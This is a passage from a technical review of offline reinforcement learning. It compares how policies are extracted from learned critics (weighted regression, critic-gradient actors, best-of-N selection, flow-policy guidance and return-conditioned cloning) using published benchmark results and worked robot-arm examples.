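where μ(s) is the policy's mean action and α sets the strength of the cloning term. The gradient depends on the slope of the critic at the policy's own action. Weighted regression uses only one number from the critic for each recorded action, and best-of-N selection uses one for each sampled action.

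### The same values, very different scores

The table shows the study's summary scores for four of the environments.

| Environment and critic | Weighted regression | Policy gradient | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL Walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| ExORL Walker, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Kitchen, SARSA | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| D4RL Walker2d, IQL | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| D4RL Walker2d, SARSA | 79 | 84 | 81 |
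| Image-based arm, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Image-based arm, CRL | 13 | 16 | 15 |

On ExORL Walker, replacing weighted regression with the policy gradient roughly doubled the score, while replacing the IQL critic with a SARSA critic hardly changed it. The policy gradient did at least as well as weighted regression in 15 of the 16 combinations, and slightly worse on the image-based arm with an IQL critic.

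The choice of critic mattered more than the extraction rule on the single-goal AntMaze task. This fits the earlier finding that one-step values fade over long distances, since no extraction rule can recover which action is better if the critic's values no longer distinguish between them.

The gradient gained four to eight points on the kitchen and Walker2d tasks. Its huge gain came on ExORL data, where the recorded behaviour was diverse but poor, so there was little worth copying.

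Varying the amounts of value data and policy data separately shows what limited each rule. On the AntMaze task with arbitrary goals, weighted regression improved mainly with more policy data at every λ, so a better critic would have made little difference. The policy gradient also improved mainly with more policy data when the cloning term was strong, but when the term was weak, it improved mainly with more value data. With α = 1, the policy gradient performed well even with a dataset of only 100,000 transitions.

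### Why weighted regression wastes the critic

Park and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that weighted regression can't leave the convex hull of the recorded actions, the region containing all their weighted averages. Their policies are Gaussians with a fixed spread, so maximising the log-probability means minimising a squared distance. The best mean action for a state is then

$$\mu(s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\big(A(s,a_i)/\lambda\big)$$

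Suppose a state has equally many recorded actions at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the critic's value for action a is −(a − 0.8)². Weighted regression gives an action of 0.22 with λ = 1 and 0.498 with λ = 0.1, and it cannot exceed 0.5 for any λ. The policy gradient gives 1.6/(2 + α), which is 0.53 for α = 1 and 0.76 for α = 0.1.

The gradient moves the policy towards the peak at 0.8 whether that peak is real or an extrapolation error. If it is real, the policy gains most of an improvement that weighted regression can't reach, because weighted regression stays within the convex hull of the recorded actions. Staying within the hull gives some protection against extrapolation errors, but it doesn't guarantee a good action. When the good recorded actions pass an obstacle on the left and on the right, their average can run straight into it.

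Another explanation is that a few actions can carry most of the weight. Park and colleagues compare a transition weighted e¹⁰ with others weighted e². In a batch with one transition weighted e¹⁰ and 999 weighted e², the single transition carries 75% of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the batch is equivalent to about 1.8 equally weighted transitions. The policy gradient weights every state equally.

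The last explanation is that every recorded action has a positive weight, so making even a terrible one more likely lowers the loss. Recorded actions in the same state compete for probability, but if states are continuous and each occurs only once, no recorded action has a competitor. A flexible enough network can then memorise every state-action pair, and the weights affect only how fast it learns each one.

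In 2020, Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues had already proved this in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* for data with only one recorded action per state. They illustrated it with online learning on BitFlip, a five-step game that pays 1 for flipping a 0 to a 1 and −1 for the reverse. Advantage-weighted regression began to fail at 8 bits, or 1,280 states. Their own method samples several actions in each state and weights them with a learned Q-function, so actions in the same state compete again. It still performed well at 30 bits, or about five billion states.

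In practice, networks generalize across similar states, so weighted regression usually does better than plain behavioral cloning. With an IQL critic, the method relies on this generalization both to learn better values and to extract a policy from them.

Park and colleagues also measured the over-fitting directly on the arbitrary-goal maze, with the 100,000-transition dataset, by comparing each policy's loss on its training data with its loss on held-out data. With 1/λ = 3, weighted regression over-fitted severely. This is ordinary over-fitting in the policy, and it happens even if the critic is fixed and accurate, so decoupling doesn't remove it. Raising λ spreads the weight over more data but brings the policy closer to behavioral cloning.

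### States that the policy meets only at run time

Like a policy trained by behavioral cloning, a policy extracted from a critic can drift into states unlike any in the training data. To measure how much this matters, Park and colleagues calculated the squared distance between the actions of learned and expert policies on three sets of states: the training data, held-out trajectories from the same dataset, and the states the learned policy visited when it ran.

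Park and colleagues pretrained IQL policies offline on six D4RL tasks and then trained them further online. In many of the tasks, only the error on states the policy visited fell as the return rose. The errors on training and held-out states often stayed flat. Of the three errors, the one on visited states was also the best predictor of the return. They conclude that offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can on the states the data cover.

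The measurements support that conclusion less firmly than they support the importance of visited states. The flat error on the training states shows only that online learning didn't reduce it, and it may have been high from the start. The visited states also change as the policy improves. A robot that no longer gets stuck in a corner stops making errors there, even if it would still act as badly there as before. All these policies came from advantage-weighted regression, so the test doesn't establish that policies from the gradient method have the same weakness. Distance from an expert's action is also misleading where several different actions are equally good, a limitation noted in the study.

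In a cleaner experiment that used cloning alone, Park and colleagues trained goal-conditioned clones on two encodings of the same maze coordinates. Each encoding could be converted exactly into the other, so both contained the same information. The two clones had nearly identical errors on training and held-out states, but very different errors on the states they visited when run, and very different success rates. Testing on held-out data from the same log therefore can't reveal this difference.

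One remedy is to collect data from more states. In two environments, Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while recording data. IQL generally did better with the noisier data, despite the worse actions, because that data covered more of the states a learned policy might reach.

Another remedy is to correct the policy while it acts. OPEX moves the policy's action a small step along the frozen critic's gradient, a ← a + η∇ₐQ(s,a). A variant keeps training the policy on the states it visits, also with a frozen critic. Both improved on plain IQL in many of eight tasks. But the starting policies again came from weighted regression, so part of the gain may come from using the critic's gradient, which would have helped during training too.

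### Better weights instead of a different rule

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, keep weighted cloning and blame the weights. They work with dual methods, which describe a policy by its visitation distribution d(s,a), the discounted frequency with which it meets each state–action pair. The ideal weight is the ratio of a good policy's visits to the dataset's visits, and it has two factors:

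$$\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}=\frac{d^{*}(s)}{d^{D}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}$$

They prove that the usual training shortcut in dual methods recovers only the second factor, which compares actions within a state. Suppose some logs show the cube on the floor because an operator dropped it. The best recorded action there gets a high weight, although a good policy would never reach that state. If the policy uses one network for all states, learning such actions can distort it in states that matter. The first factor would give these actions a weight near zero.

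In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the offline data from an additional expert dataset, then used its output to filter and weight the offline data. Cloning with these weights had a higher average score than ReBRAC or a leading dual method. A practitioner wouldn't have the expert data, but the result shows that cloning with good weights can work very well on these benchmarks.

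The practical method, IDRL, estimates both factors from the offline data alone. In each round, it discards transitions with zero weight and learns new values and weights from the rest. After the last round, it trains the policy by behavior cloning. The table shows its published D4RL scores averaged by group, with the ablation results below.

| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6) | Kitchen (3) |
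|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 77.8 | 63.8 | 53.4 |
| ReBRAC | 88.3 | 76.9 | 67.0 |
| IDRL | 90.9 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| IDRL, one round | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| IDRL, action factor only | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |

IDRL scored higher than ReBRAC in all three groups, so a policy trained by weighted cloning can compete with one of the best gradient-trained actors. But much of the gain came from filtering the data repeatedly, since the version with one round had both factors and still scored below IQL on locomotion. The version with only the action factor is also a flawed test of the weights, because its filter cuts trajectories into fragments, and the missing next steps lead to overestimated values.

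Repeated filtering also lets policy improvement affect the values again. The weights from one round determine which data the next critic is trained on, so an overvalued recorded action can stay in the dataset while better ones are removed. IDRL can't add unrecorded actions to the data, which limits the damage, and its best scores on D4RL needed only one or two rounds. Still, it decouples value and policy learning less than IQL does.

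The IDRL results don't refute Park and colleagues' comparison, because Xu, Li and colleagues didn't extract a gradient-trained policy from IDRL's own values. The two studies also have different implications for which data to use. Filtering removes states that a good policy avoids, but a policy that makes mistakes may need examples from those states to recover.

### Choosing where to go before choosing how

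Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy-Guided Imitation Approach for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the limits of copying actions by splitting the policy in two. In their method, POR, a guide-policy g(s) proposes a good next state, and an execute-policy π(a|s,s′) outputs an action to reach it. The execute-policy learns by plain cloning, with the recorded next state as an extra input:

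$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s,s')\big]$$

Bad actions are as useful as good ones for this loss, because they also show which state an action leads to. The guide-policy learns from a state-value function, either by maximising V(s′) with a penalty for unusual next states or by weighted regression on recorded next states.

In a small gridworld, the data contain two indirect routes to the goal and some random moves. A learner that picks the best recorded action in each cell needs 11 steps to reach the goal. A learner that picks the best neighbouring state, and can work out how to get there, needs only 7 or 8, because it uses moves that were not recorded in those cells but that work elsewhere in the data.

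POR averaged 76.2 on the six AntMaze datasets, compared with 63.6 for IQL, and 80.1 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 76.9. The two methods also trained their values differently, so the gain can't be attributed to extraction alone. In notes on their code, Xu and colleagues say that their new implementation of POR scored 78.6 on Hopper-medium, not the 98.2 they first published. The current version of the paper gives the lower score.

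The split also makes parts of the policy reusable. The researchers trained an execute-policy to cross four connected rooms, then kept it fixed and retrained only the guide-policy for tasks that added a river to avoid and a key to collect. POR solved both tasks. But their error bound grows with the distance between the proposed state and the recorded next states, so the guide-policy also has to stay near the data.

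POR can overestimate a state's value when good outcomes depend on luck, because its value loss applies expectile regression directly to r + γV(s′), the simpler loss that Kostrikov and colleagues rejected for IQL. If throwing the cube occasionally lands it in the drawer, the guide-policy may propose "cube in drawer" as the next state, and the execute-policy will then throw the cube. This rarely matters in nearly deterministic simulators.

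### Should anyone still use weighted regression?

Park and colleagues advise practitioners to "always use behavior-constrained policy gradient", whatever the value objective. Their results support this as a default for continuous actions when the critic is a Q-function and practitioners can test a few settings. The advice doesn't cover discrete actions, which they didn't test.

The policy gradient also can't be used with a critic that learns only state values, because such a critic has no slope with respect to the action. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) instead uses weighted regression with V(s′) − V(s) as the advantage, and notes that this credits the action with any lucky transition. It also says it chose weighted regression to stay within the hull of recorded actions. For the puzzle and cube tasks in OGBench, Park and colleagues themselves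 use weighted regression for two of the five methods and the policy gradient for the other three.

The policy gradient is riskier when nobody can tune it, because its cloning weight has to suit the data. Park and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 on ExORL and from 10 to 300 on the kitchen tasks. Without a cloning term, as in the ReBRAC ablation by Tarasov and colleagues, the policy gradient fails on most tasks. A badly tuned weighted regression tends to fail more mildly, by copying recorded actions. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) still adopts similar weights for their simplicity and stability.

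Later comparisons mostly favour the gradient. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the gradient generally beat weighted regression for choosing subgoals in manipulation tasks, but keeps weighted regression for the mazes.

Other results suggest combining the two. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaced ReBRAC's cloning penalty with advantage-weighted cloning but kept the critic's gradient. The hybrid beat ReBRAC on six of nine datasets and IQL on seven, regardless of how many policies were tested online. ReBRAC beat it that consistently on only one dataset. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) also trains its actor with the critic's gradient. There, weights similar to the hybrid's did slightly better than the method's own on standard tasks but worse on harder ones, such as those with humanoids or three cubes.

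Changing the regression targets can also let a policy choose actions outside the convex hull of the recorded ones. In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an auxiliary policy searches a limited neighbourhood of each recorded action for a better one. The final policy then learns by weighted regression towards these improved actions, without affecting the critic. It can therefore choose actions better than any in the data if the critic ranks the nearby actions correctly.

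## A cloned policy steered by a critic at run time

Most of the policies described so far learn from the critic's values, even when value learning is decoupled. In a stricter separation, one network learns to imitate the recorded actions, another learns their values, and the two are combined only when the robot acts.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to combine them. In each state, the clone β̂ proposes N actions, and the robot executes the one that the critic values most:

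$$a=\arg\max_{a_i}\;\hat Q(s,a_i),\qquad a_1,\dots,a_N\sim\hat\beta(\cdot\mid s)$$

This method usually scored below an actor trained with the critic's gradient in Park and colleagues' comparison of extraction rules, but it has practical advantages. The clone learns from a fixed target, as in any supervised problem, and engineers can change N without retraining either network. Lin and colleagues note that one large clone can also serve many tasks, with a small critic for each.

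### From EMaQ to robot models

The idea began with *EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020), which simplified BCQ by removing the network that shifts its sampled actions. EMaQ uses best-of-N both when acting and in the critic's targets, so the critic isn't decoupled. The targets use the sampled actions the critic currently ranks highest, as in plain Q-learning, although the clone limits the choice. SfBC, the method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022), uses a diffusion model as the clone and still trains its critic on actions from the resulting policy. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) fully separates the two by combining an IQL critic with a diffusion clone that plays no part in value learning. V-GPS, from *Steering Your Generalists* (2024), applies a separate critic to pretrained robot policies and needs only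 samples from them.

IDQL averaged 79.1 on six AntMaze datasets and 82.1 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 63.0 and 76.9 for the original IQL. Both methods use the same kind of critic, so most of the gain probably comes from the policy. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also tried training the diffusion model with advantage weights, but this didn't help. They point to the same weakness of weighted regression in flexible models that Park and colleagues described.

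### Why more candidates can make the policy worse

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that in EMaQ, with exact values, increasing the number of candidates N never makes the policy worse, provided the critic's targets use the same N as the policy. With N = 1 the critic evaluates β, and as N grows the policy approaches the best one that uses only β's actions.

Errors in the critic can lead the policy to choose a worse action. Suppose the robot arm again holds the cube above the open drawer. Of the clone's proposals, 20% lower the cube carefully and are worth 0.9, 78% lower it clumsily and are worth 0.5, and 2% throw it and are worth 0.1. The critic values the first two kinds correctly but values throwing at 0.95. The arm then throws the cube whenever at least one of the N proposals is a throw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

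| N | Chance of throwing | Critic's average value for the chosen action | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.94 | 0.21 |

The critic's estimate rises with each row of the table, while the true value peaks at N = 8. A few candidates usually include a careful action. Adding more mainly makes the arm more likely to choose an action that the critic overvalues.

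This over-optimisation needs only one maximisation over a fixed critic, so it differs from iterative error exploitation, and decoupling does not remove it. Decoupling does stop the error from spreading to the values of earlier states. If the targets also used best-of-8, as EMaQ's would, the previous state's target would use a value of 0.85 when the policy earns only 0.73.

N also limits the damage. The robot can execute only proposed actions, so selection can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most N. The same limit applies to good actions. If the clone proposes an excellent action once in a thousand samples, 32 candidates will include it only about 3% of the time.

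In EMaQ, sampling five candidates already improved greatly on the clone in almost all the locomotion tasks, but returns tended to fall with larger N on the medium-expert datasets. The quality of the clone also mattered a great deal. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared two kinds of generative model that earned almost identical returns on their own, but with one of them EMaQ did much worse and never improved steadily with N. A clone's average return is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its rare proposals, which are the most likely to be selected if the critic overvalues them.

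Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found something similar. With a plain network as the diffusion clone, larger N lowered scores, especially on AntMaze. With a residual network and layer normalisation, larger N raised them on locomotion tasks and made little difference on AntMaze. The plain network also produced more samples far from the data than the residual network in two-dimensional tests.

### A gain with no feedback loop to break

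Lin and colleagues make the strongest case for fully separating policy and critic training. They compare methods on 30 goal-reaching tasks from OGBench, five in each of six environments. Their clone is a flow-matching policy, which turns random noise into an action over several small steps. They train it for a million gradient steps, freeze it, and then train a critic for another million. In the table of success rates below, a "trained actor" is one that learns from the critic during training.

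| Environment | Clone alone | IQL critic, trained actor | IQL critic, frozen clone | Q-learning critic, frozen clone | CRL, trained actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 25% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 88% |
| Humanoid maze | 7% | 19% | 50% | 33% | 69% |
| AntSoccer | 15% | 78% | 93% | 89% | 36% |
| Two cubes | 6% | 67% | 79% | 61% | 37% |
| Scene | 31% | 64% | 71% | 58% | 26% |
| 16-button puzzle | 1% | 28% | 84% | 87% | 0% |

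With an IQL critic, replacing the trained actor with the frozen clone raised the average success rate from 47.9% to 68.5%. Lin and colleagues argue that separating policy learning from value learning breaks a loop in which the actor moves towards actions the critic overvalues and amplifies its overestimates.

That can't explain the gain with IQL, because its critic learns the same values with either policy. A trained actor can exploit errors in those values but can't add to them. The 20-point difference must come from how each policy uses the critic, along with any advantage from tuning.

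An ablation on the 16-button puzzle supports this reading. Lin and colleagues applied best-of-N to the trained actor's own proposals as well as the clone's:

| Policy that proposes the actions | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained actor | 32.0% | 63.6% | 71.6% | 64.9% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| Frozen clone | 0.0% | 32.0% | 64.4% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

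Selection alone raised the trained actor's score from 32.0% to 71.6%, closing 86% of the gap to the clone's best score. The remaining 6.6 points are within the noise, since the two best scores have standard deviations of 10.6 and 7.7. With up to four candidates, the trained actor did better than the clone, presumably because its proposals were better to begin with.

The frozen clone can also decline at larger N, although Lin and colleagues take the trained actor's decline there as further evidence of the loop. On the two-cube task with an IQL critic, the clone's success rate rose from 5% with one candidate to 69% with two and 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. Choosing at random among 32 candidates gave about 7%, so the critic's ranking produced the gain. The ranking must also have caused the decline, because the clone and the critic were both fixed.

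Small improvements in each choice compound over a task, so a single extra candidate can produce the jump from 5% to 69%. If a task needs 30 good choices in a row and the clone makes each with probability 0.9, it succeeds 4% of the time. A perfect critic choosing between two proposals raises the probability of each good choice to 0.99 and the success rate to 74%.

### How far the scores and the drift measure can be trusted

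Lin and colleagues chose N separately for each task from six values, using the average over the five evaluation seeds. This favours the method, because the best of six noisy averages is partly due to luck. If all six settings were equally good and each average had an independent error of about 3 points, the best would look nearly 4 points better than it was, which is too little to account for a gain of 20 points.

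On four of the 30 tasks, three of them AntMaze tasks, the IQL version used N = 1. With that setting the critic has no effect and the method is plain cloning, yet on one of these tasks its reported success rate is 11%, while the clone's own is 24%. Differences of that size on single tasks are therefore unreliable.

To show the loop more directly, Lin and colleagues measured how far actors drift from a clone in AntSoccer. They sampled actions from the clone, projected them onto two dimensions, and marked a region that should contain 95% of the clone's actions. After training, 6.8% of a cloned policy's actions fell outside the region, compared with 31.3% for an actor trained with advantage weights and 16.8% for one trained with the critic's gradient.

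The measurement shows that both actors moved towards actions with higher critic values, but not that the critic's errors grew as a result. An action outside the region isn't necessarily out-of-distribution. The actor that left the region most often was trained on recorded actions, so it may have chosen good actions that were rare in the data. A two-dimensional projection can also hide actions that are unusual in the other dimensions.

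Best-of-N selection could do badly on the same test. If a clone proposes an action outside the region 5% of the time, the chance of at least one such action among 16 proposals is 56%. A critic that always preferred those actions would send the robot outside the region more often than either trained actor did. Lin and colleagues applied the measure only to the actors' actions without selection.

They also trained CQL on the two-cube environment with different penalty weights. The share of actions outside the region was lowest with a weight of 2, but success was highest with a weight of 10. Even stronger penalties lowered the success rate without reducing drift. Drift is therefore a poor stand-in for performance. They describe the results as a trade-off between staying near the data and choosing valuable actions, which full separation avoids. Best-of-N still has this trade-off, but N controls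 it instead of the penalty weight, and finding a good N requires no retraining.

CRL, which learns values without bootstrapping, reached 88% on AntMaze with an actor trained jointly with the critic. The best frozen clone, which used a third kind of critic, reached 49%. CRL also led on the humanoid maze. These results are a counterexample to the claim that joint training is the main problem, and they fit the evidence that errors over time steps dominate on long navigation tasks.

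The good scores of the plain Q-learning critic are hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues give no formula for its targets. With continuous actions, a maximum over next actions has to come from sampled candidates, an optimiser or a learned actor. Lin and colleagues say that the clone only proposes actions and, unlike EMaQ's, takes no part in value learning, which seems to rule out candidates sampled from the clone. If the targets instead used recorded next actions, the critic would be a SARSA critic and its safety would be unsurprising. Until the targets are known, the scores are weak evidence that ordinary Q-learning is safe with a frozen clone.

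### Following the critic's slope

Best-of-N uses the critic only to rank finished actions, so it finds good actions slowly when actions have many dimensions. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) present Q-Guided Flow (QGF), which uses the critic's gradient instead and still leaves the clone's weights unchanged.

It starts from the same target as advantage-weighted regression, a policy proportional to β̂(a|s)·exp(wQ(s,a)), where a larger w gives the critic more influence. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the action gives

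$$\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla_a\log\hat\beta(a\mid s)+w\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

The first term points towards actions that are likely under the clone, and the second towards actions with high critic values. QGF approximates their sum during the clone's sampling process.

A flow-matching policy learns a velocity v(s,a,t), the direction in which to move a partly formed action a at time t. Sampling begins with random noise at t = 0 and ends with a finished action at t = 1. QGF divides this into ten steps of length δ = 0.1 and does the following at each one:

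1. Guess the finished action by following the current velocity all the way to the end: â = a + (1 − t)·v(s,a,t).
2. Compute the critic's gradient at that guess, g = ∇Q(s,â).
3. Move the partly formed action by δ·(v + w·g).

Suppose that at t = 0.5 the partly formed action is 0.2 and the velocity is 0.4. The guess is then 0.4. If the critic's slope at that guess is 2 and w = 0.1, the action moves to 0.26, whereas the clone alone would move it to 0.24.

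The guess is needed because the critic was trained only on finished actions. An earlier method, QFQL, takes the gradient at the partly formed action. The critic rates QFQL's final actions higher than those found by best-of-N, yet QFQL has a lower success rate than QGF. Zhou and colleagues found that QFQL's actions were also the farthest from the dataset. As in the cube example, the search for high values had selected actions that the critic overrated. A large w can cause the same problem in QGF.

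QGF only roughly approximates its target policy. It omits the factor in the full derivative that accounts for how the guess changes with the partly formed action. Zhou and colleagues found that this simpler version worked better, apparently because including that factor makes the gradient very sensitive to small changes in the action.

### The same critic for every method

The main experiment covers 20 OGBench tasks, with 100 million transitions in each dataset and actions grouped into sequences of five. Every method used the same kind of IQL critic. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method on two of the five tasks in every environment, then ran ten seeds on all five. The table gives success rates after 500,000 training steps.

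| Method | How it uses the critic | Three cubes | Four cubes | 16-button puzzle | Scene | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QGF | Gradient at the guess, when acting | 70.1% | 6.9% | 47.6% | 87.0% | 52.9% |
| QFQL | Gradient at the unfinished action, when acting | 50.3% | 3.9% | 33.9% | 86.9% | 43.8% |
| GradStep | Gradient steps on the finished action, when acting | 18.5% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 20.9% | 11.8% |
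| EDP | Gradient at a similar guess, in training | 74.3% | 13.8% | 38.2% | 78.1% | 51.1% |
| QAM | Gradient passed back through the clone's steps, in training | 29.9% | 3.5% | 39.6% | 89.6% | 40.7% |

QGF and EDP perform about equally well overall. EDP, which trains its actor with the critic's gradient, did better on both cube environments, while QGF did better on the puzzle and Scene. Both estimate the finished action in the same way, so this estimate seems to matter more than whether the critic influences the policy during training or at run time.

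Every critic came from IQL, so the comparison can't measure the benefit of learning values separately from the policy. It does show that a policy trained only by cloning can match the best of the trained actors when both use the same values.

Best-of-N was also competitive. With four candidates it did worse than QGF, and with 16 it did slightly better. QGF with four candidates matched best-of-16. Zhou and colleagues report that best-of-N needs orders of magnitude more arithmetic. The extra arithmetic may not matter much for small networks on a parallel processor, since producing and ranking 32 single actions took about half a millisecond in Lin and colleagues' test.

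The amount of training data mattered more for the critic than for the clone. When Zhou and colleagues trained the clone on a quarter of the data and the critic on all of it, QGF performed about as well as before. Training the critic on a quarter of the data lowered performance on some tasks, even when the clone was trained on all of it.

### Larger networks

Fully separating policy learning from value learning should make larger policies easier to use, since cloning is a stable supervised problem. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the three-cube tasks by enlarging both the policy and the critic. When they increased the size from 0.8 million to 3.2 million parameters, QGF's performance rose nearly fourfold, while QAM's did not improve. At 12.7 million parameters both methods over-fitted, but QGF's performance fell less, and QAM could no longer complete the tasks.

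They attribute QGF's advantage to its policy not having to follow a critic that keeps changing during training. This problem differs from iterative error exploitation, because QAM's critic also came from IQL, so its actor had to follow a changing critic but did not influence it. The test also covers only one environment and one trained-actor method. EDP, which had scored higher than QGF on the same tasks, might have scaled better than QAM. The losses at the largest size show that ordinary over-fitting remains even when value and policy learning are completely separate.

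### A critic that learned with a policy in the loop

So far the critics had learned without a policy. Zhou and colleagues then gave QGF a critic from an interleaved version of QAM, whose targets use the actor's own next actions:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_{\text{QAM}}}\big[\bar Q(s',a')\big]$$

On the same 20 tasks, with four seeds each, QGF did much better with this critic than with the IQL critic. It also did better than QAM's own actor, which had helped train this critic.

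This result counts against the view that value learning should not involve the policy. The changing policy could have exploited the critic's errors, yet the resulting critic was more useful. The large datasets may partly explain this. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' gridworlds, repeated improvement beat a single step when the data covered the states where errors would otherwise be large. A learned policy can also find good continuations that are rare in the data, whereas IQL with τ = 0.9 gives them limited weight.

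The comparison is seriously confounded, however, because the interleaved critic was the average of ten networks and the IQL critic was the minimum of two. Averaging ten networks cancels more of their independent errors, and taking a minimum can distort the ranking of actions by penalising those on which the networks disagree. Either difference could have made the interleaved critic's gradient more accurate, even if training it alongside the policy did not. Zhou and colleagues do not report results for an IQL critic averaged over ten networks, which would be a fair comparison.

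Even so, QAM's actor was useful for supplying next actions to the critic, although a steered clone was better at acting. One actor usually fills both roles, but a method can therefore interleave value and policy learning and then deploy a different policy.

### A frozen policy can still affect its critic

*QPILOTS* (2026) uses nearly the same steering method as QGF. The critic never changes the clone's weights, but this is not enough to decouple value learning on OGBench, where the critic's targets take their next actions from the steered policy, which depends on the critic. If the critic overvalues throwing the cube, steering moves the next action towards a throw, which raises the target for the previous state.

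Two features restrain this loop. On most tasks, the method subtracts half the standard deviation of ten critics' estimates from their average, which lowers the value of actions for which their estimates differ. It also rescales the critic's gradient to the length of the clone's velocity before multiplying it by a steering strength α. A false peak in the critic can still push the action in the wrong direction, but the peak's steepness doesn't affect the size of the push. The best α was between 0.2 and 0.5 in nine of the ten environments and 2.0 in the other, the 16-button puzzle.

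*QPILOTS* has two variants. The simpler one, like QGF, uses a single guess at the finished action, and the other uses an extra network to draw several. After a million offline steps on 50 tasks, their average success rates were 44% and 48%, compared with 46% for the best trained-actor method. An IQL critic with best-of-32 selection averaged 34% but was ahead on both humanoid mazes, for example by 86% to 71% on the medium one. The comparison scores come from an earlier paper, and the methods differ in more than their critics. The results suggest that the loop did no obvious harm over this period, although final scores alone can't show whether any run had peaked earlier.

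After another 500,000 steps with online interaction, the two variants reached 89% and 90%, ahead of every other method. These results are weak evidence about stability on fixed data, because the robot could now try the actions its critic overvalued.

Sampling next actions from a pretrained robot model with about three billion parameters for every critic update would have been too slow, so the researchers used a SARSA critic. On six simulated tasks, training this critic online raised the average success rate from 26% to 76% with the simpler variant, without changing the robot model. Best-of-5 selection reached 40%. Steering increased the time to choose an action from 113 to 114 milliseconds, while best-of-20 took 158.

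The steered policy still influences this SARSA critic, but only through the new data that it collects.

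## Supervised policies conditioned on return or advantage

Best-of-N selection and gradient guidance leave the clone unchanged and use the critic when the robot acts. Other methods add the evaluation to the training data. Each recorded action gets a label for how well it turned out, and the policy learns to predict the action from the state and the label. Policy learning is ordinary supervised learning on all the data, good and bad. At run time, the robot gives the policy a high label.

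### Asking for a high return

The simplest label is g, the return that followed the action in the log:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,g)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s,g)\big]$$

Conditioning a supervised policy on observed return needs no critic and no bootstrapping, so it rules out both iterative error exploitation and value errors that grow over time steps. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) proposed using returns as labels in this way, because even a bad action is a perfect example of how to get a bad return. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict actions from the desired return and the history so far, and reported results as good as those of the best value-based methods on Atari and locomotion tasks.

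In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) got competitive results without a transformer, using a plain network with two hidden layers, provided that its size and regularisation suited the dataset. The method was comparatively weak on random data. It could still over-fit, and the loss on held-out data was not a reliable guide to choosing settings. On AntMaze, the policy beat every value-based method in the comparison, but there it was conditioned on a position the robot later reached instead of a return, so using it requires knowing where the goal is.

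### Why the best return can pick the worse action

With unlimited data, Bayes' rule gives the policy that this training produces:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

A policy conditioned on a return g favours actions that often came before that return, whether through skill or luck. Suppose that lowering the cube into the drawer always returns 0.9. Throwing it is quicker and returns 1 when it works, but it works one time in ten and otherwise returns 0. The operators did each half the time. Every recorded return of 1 came from a throw, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always throws and gets 0.1 on average, however much data it is trained on.

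Conditioning on 0.9 would solve that case, but sometimes no label works. Suppose a firm grip succeeds 90% of the time and a loose grip 10%, and the operators used the firm grip in only 10% of attempts. Successful attempts with each grip then make up 9% of the data, so a policy conditioned on success uses each grip half the time and succeeds half the time. The only other label is failure. A critic that evaluates β would value the firm grip at 0.9 and the loose grip at 0.1, so one step of policy improvement would select the firm grip.

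Both gambles follow examples by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They also prove a bound. Suppose each step departs from a deterministic outcome with probability at most ε, and at least a fraction α of the trajectories from each starting state reach the requested return. With rewards between 0 and 1 over H steps, the policy falls short of the request by at most

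$$\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2$$

The ratio ε/α matters most, because the rarer a return is, the more likely luck produced it. If the environment is deterministic and the data contain the best possible return from every starting state, conditioning on that return gives an optimal policy.

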